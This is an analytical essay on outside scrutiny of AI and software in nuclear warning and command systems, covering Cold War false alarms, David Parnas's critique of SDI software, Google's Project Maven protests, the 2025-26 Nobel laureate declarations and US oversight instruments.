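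Profit may also affect what the buyer learns. A company selling warning software gains from a test showing that it correctly identifies thousands of ordinary launches, but gains nothing from paying for the long, difficult trials that might reveal a rare error shared with the radar software. A procurement official who reads in a brochure that the software was extensively tested could trust it too readily, as the West Point cadets did. Buyers would have to run their own tests to learn how reliable it is.

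## Should outsiders scrutinise this technology, and what has scrutiny achieved?

Outsiders should scrutinise AI in nuclear command because the people responsible for warning systems have sometimes been badly wrong about how safe those systems were. But past scrutiny has been better at exposing problems than at fixing them. Congressional inquiries and declassified records supplied much of what the public knows about American false alarms. A computer scientist who resigned from a Pentagon panel in 1985 started a public argument about missile-defence software, but the programme continued. In 2018, Google's workers got the company to give up a military contract and promise not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise less than seven years later.

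Supporters of scrutiny make five main arguments:

| Argument from | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | An accidental nuclear war would kill people who had no part in the decision. People should have a say in dangers that others impose on them. | The public should have a say in how AI enters nuclear command. |
| Secrecy | Officials can classify the evidence of their own mistakes. Hidden mistakes are more likely to recur. | Someone independent should see the record of failures. |
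| Conflicts of interest | The people who know a system best often gain from its approval. People judge less carefully when they gain from one answer. | Someone with nothing to gain should check their judgement. |
| Expertise | A small group can share a blind spot. Experts can find some flaws without secret information. | Outside experts should examine the design. |
| Refusal | Armed forces need skills that few people have. Those people can withhold their work. | Workers can block or limit uses they consider dangerous. |

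### Should the people at risk have a say?

In December 2025, 118 countries voted at the United Nations for human control of nuclear command. None of them has nuclear weapons, but they could suffer terribly from a nuclear war. They had very little influence because the resolution wasn't binding. Citizens of a nuclear-armed democracy have more influence because they elect the government, but they can't use it to oppose a program they don't know about.

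Delaying new warning computers for review is also dangerous, because the old ones stay in service and the public bears the risk of their failures. In June 1980, a faulty chip caused two false alarms, and both times American bomber crews were sent to start their engines.

A rough calculation shows how much delay a review might justify. Suppose the old equipment carries a yearly risk of accidental war of 1 in 50,000, and its replacement would halve this to 1 in 100,000. A year's delay then adds a risk of 1 in 100,000. But suppose the replacement might have a hidden flaw that raises its yearly risk to 1 in 10,000, and that nobody else would find the flaw during 20 years of service. Finding it would remove a total risk of:

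20 × (1/10,000 − 1/100,000) = 0.0018, or about 1 in 560

A year-long review would therefore be worthwhile if it had better than a 1 in 180 chance of finding such a flaw. The numbers are invented, and the answer would change if the old equipment were close to failing. Reviewers can also avoid most of the delay by working while engineers are still designing the system. The Sentinel missile is years late mainly because of cost and construction problems, not outside scrutiny.

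### What did disclosure of the false alarms achieve?

Newspapers reported the American false alarm of 9 November 1979 within days. Defense Secretary Harold Brown privately assured President Carter that it couldn't happen again, but similar errors followed within months. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated and published their findings in 1980, and Congress's auditors at the GAO followed up in 1981 and 1985.

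The episode supports the argument from secrecy, since Brown's assurance was wrong and the public learned this only long afterwards, from declassified papers. It is harder to show that the inquiry made the warning system safer, because NORAD had already switched to a different computer in June 1980, before the senators reported. The inquiry's clearest benefit was a detailed public record, without which outsiders would know far less about how often officers had to deal with doubtful signals and how they recognised the false ones.

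The Soviet Union kept its false alarm of September 1983 secret, and the story came out only in the 1990s. No public inquiry questioned the witnesses while their memories were fresh, and accounts still differ on what Stanislav Petrov told his superiors.

Defenders of secrecy reply that it protects deterrence. If the Soviet Union had published the cause of the 1983 alarm, American planners would have learned when sunlight was most likely to confuse its satellites. This is a good reason to withhold technical details, at least until engineers have fixed the fault, but a much weaker one for withholding the number of serious alarms, how long each lasted and whether a person or a machine caught the error. Hart and Goldwater published that kind of information during a tense period of the Cold War.

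Disclosure did cause diplomatic trouble. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter to complain within a week of the November alarm. But Brezhnev had good reason to worry, and keeping the alarm secret wouldn't have made the computers safer.

The case for withholding details may be stronger for AI than it was for the computers of 1980. NORAD could replace a faulty chip and then explain what had gone wrong, but a weakness in a trained network may be hard to remove, so a published description could help an enemy for years.

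### Could outsiders judge the software for Star Wars?

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was meant to shoot down Soviet missiles with weapons in space and on the ground. Computers would have to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys, aim the weapons and check whether they had hit.

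The Pentagon set up a panel to study the software and paid its members $1,000 a day. One of them was David Parnas, who had helped write software for a naval attack aircraft and held secret clearances. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reports that he resigned on 28 June 1985, after attending the panel's first meeting. Parnas thought nobody could ever have good reason to trust this software, though he had no objection to weapons in general.

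Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, explained why in eight short essays. He began with how software differs from older kinds of engineering. In an analogue device, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so engineers who test a few cases can be fairly confident about the cases in between. With software, a few tests do not justify this confidence, because a tiny change in the input can send a program down a completely different path. Engineers also cannot test every case. A program with only 100 yes-or-no settings has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

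SDI added problems of its own:

- Programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of the attack.
- Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a war.
- The war would be too short for anyone to find and correct a mistake.
- The enemy would be destroying or jamming parts of the network, and nobody could predict which parts.

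Parnas accepted that software can sometimes keep working when parts of a system fail. But he had seen this succeed only when the failures were predictable, rare and independent of one another, when the system had spare capacity, and when missing a deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear attack.

The officer in charge of the work, Commander James Offutt, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current methods would not produce reliable programs. But he said that SDI was a research programme meant to find better methods, and that computer simulations could provide realistic tests.

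Unlike Parnas, the rest of the panel thought the software was possible. Its report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), concluded that the necessary technology could be ready within several years. But it also called command and battle management "the paramount strategic defense problem" and rejected the plan to design the weapons first and write the software afterwards. The panel preferred a loosely coordinated system, because testers could then judge the whole from the performance of small parts.

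Two supporters of the software debated Parnas before a Senate subcommittee that December (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories pointed out that the American telephone network was more reliable than its individual parts. Parnas answered that people used the telephone network constantly and that it didn't have to work while an enemy was trying to break it. He also said his criticism applied to decentralised designs.

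Congress's Office of Technology Assessment largely sided with the critics in 1988. It found a "significant probability" that the system would suffer a catastrophic failure, defined as losing at least 90% of performance, the first time anyone used it in a real war. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) objected that the critics had judged a system nobody had designed yet and had wrongly assumed one central computer would run it. According to the Eastport panel's preliminary estimate, a defence with no coordination would need only 20% more weapons than a perfectly coordinated one.

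That was a good answer to the argument about size, but the designers of decentralised software still wouldn't know what Soviet decoys would look like. The Heritage Foundation also argued that simulations could be realistic because a computer can't distinguish a simulated attack from a real one. Even if that is true, a simulation would contain only the tricks its designers had thought of, which was Parnas's point.

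The United States never built the system Reagan had described, and the Clinton administration ended SDI in its original form in 1993. We can't give Parnas much credit for that, because the Cold War had ended and the weapons were proving expensive and difficult to build. We also can't tell whether his resignation influenced the panel's recommendations. But he did make a serious technical weakness public, and as a result a Pentagon official partly conceded it and senators could hear both sides.

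### Do outsiders know enough, and do they have motives of their own?

Parnas was only partly an outsider, since the Pentagon had invited him in and given him a security clearance. But his argument didn't depend on classified information. The Eastport panel noted that everything it had discussed as a group was unclassified. Any competent software engineer could have made the same case from public information, and several did.

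Outsiders could probably identify general flaws in AI for nuclear command, but not confirm that a particular system has them. An outside expert can explain that two warning programs trained on the same simulations may make the same mistake, but would need to see the training data to find out whether the United States has two such programs. The objection that outsiders lack the facts is therefore a better argument for giving some of them access than for ignoring them.

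The SDI debate is also a test case for the argument from conflicts of interest. Parnas wrote that many researchers saw the programme as a "pot of gold just waiting to be tapped". The Eastport panel met for 17 days, so a member who attended every day could have earned $17,000 at the official rate of $1,000 a day. That doesn't show that the money changed anyone's conclusion, since the panel included academics who may simply have thought the problem was hard but solvable.

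Critics have motives too. In *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz defended the Eastport report against Parnas and another critic, and accused each of responding "according to his own crusade". Campaigners may want attention or donations, and a think tank may favour a programme for political reasons. The best remedy is for both sides to publish their reasoning, so that readers can check the arguments without guessing at motives. Parnas published his reasoning and also gave up the fee.

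AI companies have more at stake than the panel did. Kimball told the Nobel laureates' assembly in July 2026 that the men who run these companies have a moral duty to help but "cannot be counted on" to prevent the dangers. The remark is too sweeping, because Anthropic had recently risked a lot of business to keep two limits on military use. But a safeguard that depends on one company's willingness to lose money is weak, so Kimball is right to prefer laws and democratic oversight.

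### What happened after Google's workers refused?

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI. Google supplied software that could pick out objects such as vehicles. Many of its employees learned of the contract early in 2018, and more than 3,000 signed a letter asking the company to cancel it and to promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned.

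Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published AI principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. But it said it would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

The workers won most of what they wanted from Google but didn't stop Maven, which other companies, including Palantir, continued. Google also weakened its policy. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, and in 2024 it dismissed about 50 workers after protests against its contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles. That summer it signed a Pentagon AI agreement worth up to $200 million.

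So refusal worked for a while at one company. The argument holds only if the customer can't easily find the same skills elsewhere, and this customer could. Workers would have more power if the staff of several suppliers refused together, or if only one company could do the job. To refuse work on nuclear command, they would also have to know what their software was for. An engineer who improves a program for summarising documents may never learn that an intelligence agency uses it in a crisis.

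The most serious objection to this kind of pressure is that it restrains open societies more than closed ones. Chinese engineers can't safely publish a letter telling the army to cancel a contract. If American workers refuse military work and Chinese workers can't, the United States might lose a useful capability while China keeps it.

This is a strong objection to refusing the work but a weak one to independent checking. A worker who refuses deprives the country of a capability, whereas an auditor who finds that a warning program mistakes sunlight for a missile launch helps improve it. The country benefits from the repair even if its rival never inspects its own systems. A review can still reveal weaknesses to a rival or take up engineers' time, but an open society that finds more of its own errors has an advantage over a closed one that hides them.

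### What did the Nobel laureates ask for in 2025 and 2026?

Scientists have also tried to influence nuclear policy through public declarations. In July 2025, about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago at a meeting proposed by the physicists Brian Schmidt and David Gross. The hosts included the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Lab, and Pugwash, an international network of scientists that works on disarmament (Pugwash, *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War*, 2025).

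A larger meeting followed a year later, on 14–16 July 2026, at the pope's summer residence at Castel Gandolfo and in Rome. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) and the organisers of the Chicago assembly initiated it, and the Vatican hosted it, according to IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The Catholic foundation Domus Communis and a dozen other institutions helped, according to Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration*. Much of the inspiration came from Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, published that May.

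More than 200 people took part. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) counted 30 laureates and laureate organisations and 20 leading figures in AI. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended, as did religious leaders and former heads of state. Mares's *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'* reports that a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences also attended. Jason Pruet of OpenAI spoke on the panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems. Critics could question the AI companies directly, but attending didn't commit the companies to anything.

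The participants adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), usually called the Rome Declaration. The table compares it with the declaration the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) issued in Chicago.

| Subject | Chicago, 2025 | Rome, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Meaningful and enhanced" control of nuclear command | No automated final decision to launch; a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI |
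| Who decides on nuclear use | At least two people | No specific demand |
| Time to decide | More time to judge warnings and decide on force | More time, lower alert levels and a move away from launch on warning |
| Reviews of nuclear systems | No specific demand | Fail-safe reviews |
| Arms control | A successor to New START and talks with China | Elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed period |
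| AI developers | No specific demand | Publish the principles that guide their models and accept liability for breaches |

The participants in Rome also called for a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI development. They wanted organisations not to start fully automated self-improvement of AI unless they could monitor it and, if necessary, stop it. But they didn't ask developers to refuse nuclear work or to disclose which military contracts might affect it.

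The key words in the treaty proposal are vague. A government could agree to ban "reckless" integration and then describe its own as careful. For instance, the declaration does not make clear whether showing officers only a single confidence score would be reckless or would still leave them "meaningful human control". Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* describes the meaning of that phrase as a recurring theme of the discussions, so the participants evidently knew of the problem. Mares's report described a ban on AI in nuclear launch systems, which made the proposal sound firmer than it was.

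The demand for fail-safe reviews has a narrow stated purpose, which is to protect nuclear forces from "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI". That wording covers hacking better than errors in a government's own software. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin argues for broader reviews that would also test the safeguards against accidental and mistaken use, and repeat the tests as the technology changed.

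Gryazin judges the Chicago proposals on human control and decision time to be more specific than the Rome ones. He is right about human control. The Chicago demand that two people take part in any decision on nuclear use would end the American president's sole authority, and anyone could see whether the law had changed. But the Rome proposals were more specific about decision time, because they named launch on warning and high alert levels as things to change.

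The organisers also drew different conclusions from the same meeting. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs the physicians' group, said that the integration of AI into nuclear systems "cannot be reversed", and that nuclear weapons must therefore be abolished. Gryazin thinks governments could reduce the danger from AI long before they agree to disarm. If Mitchell is right that the integration is irreversible, a treaty to control it may come too late to do much.

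Official support came mainly from the hosts. Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the pope's vicar general for Rome, endorsed the declaration, and the city's mayor greeted the participants (Castellano Lubov, 2026, *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*). In September, Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reported no response from any nuclear-armed government. Clarke also reported that more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders had asked the US government on 29 July to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Their statement came soon after the assembly, but the timing doesn't show that the assembly prompted it.

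The Chicago declaration has had little visible effect so far. It called on Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START, but the treaty expired in early 2026 without a replacement. Gross thinks public pressure would achieve more than appeals to leaders. He told reporters in Rome that young people would be "marching in the streets" again if they knew how great the danger was.

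### Which instruments can reach inside a classified system?

Protesters can't read classified code, so a democracy has to rely on people who have access but don't answer to the programme's managers, and on rules that let some of their findings reach the public. The table describes how the main oversight instruments work in the United States.

| Instrument | What it can reach | What the public can learn |
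|---|---|---|
| Reports to Congress | Classified programmes, budgets and tests, if members ask about them | Whatever the committees publish |
| Independent audits | Secret records, managers and test results | Usually an unclassified version of the findings |
| Cleared reviewers | Potentially everything, including code, training data and crew procedures | A summary, if the government allows one |
| Whistleblower protection | Problems that managers have hidden from everyone else | Often nothing directly |
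| Records requests | Unclassified papers and older, declassified ones | Often a great deal, but late |
| Publication of contracts | Suppliers, prices and general purposes of unclassified work | The same information |

Congress has the most power, because it can make funding conditional on answers. It ordered the 2019 study of presidential decision time and the fail-safe review of 2021. The Arms Control Association wants military officials in nuclear-armed states to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations and what they do to reduce the risks. A useful report to Congress would list every machine-learning program whose output can reach a warning centre, with the date of its last update and the results of its last independent test. Legislators would still need help to understand the answers, and in 1995 Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had examined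 the SDI software for it.

Kimball has also suggested that nuclear-armed states report to a standing international group of experts. That group would learn far less than Congress does, since each government would tell it only what it was willing to tell its rivals. But it could still ask governments to explain what they mean by human control.

Auditors can check whether the answers are true. The GAO's staff can hold security clearances, and its work on NORAD in the 1980s shows that auditors can examine a secret warning system and still publish useful conclusions. But the GAO can only recommend changes. Its auditors would also need specialist help to judge a trained network, because the network's faults may not appear in any document.

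Cleared reviewers could provide that help by running the program on cases its developers had never seen and testing whether two sensors' programs make the same mistakes. But the government chooses the reviewers and can stop them from publishing secrets. Parnas could explain his objections publicly because they rested on general principles, whereas a reviewer who had found a specific fault in secret code could not. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring an unclassified summary of every review, including any dissent.

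An employee may know about a fault that reviewers never see, for instance because a manager left a failed test out of the file. American law protects employees who take classified concerns through approved channels, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but not those who give the same secrets to a newspaper. An employer can also punish a critic in ways that are hard to prove, and courts seldom second-guess a decision to revoke a security clearance. The engineer Richard Ruquist left a major SDI contractor in 1987 to criticise the programme publicly, as he explains in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars and a Good Job*. A country that wants to hear such criticism early has to make it safe for current employees to speak.

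Records requests are most useful for historical research. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its documents, but the agency can withhold properly classified ones, and the law doesn't cover a private supplier's own files. The National Security Archive's collection on the 1979 false alarm didn't appear until 2012, too late to help anyone repair the computers, though the papers could still correct the historical record. Requests for unclassified policies, training rules and test standards could produce results much sooner.

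Published contracts can give outsiders an early sign that a military is buying something new. They are also one of the few sources of information on closed societies, as the study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests showed. But public databases omit secret contracts, and a short description of an unclassified one may reveal little about where the software's output goes.
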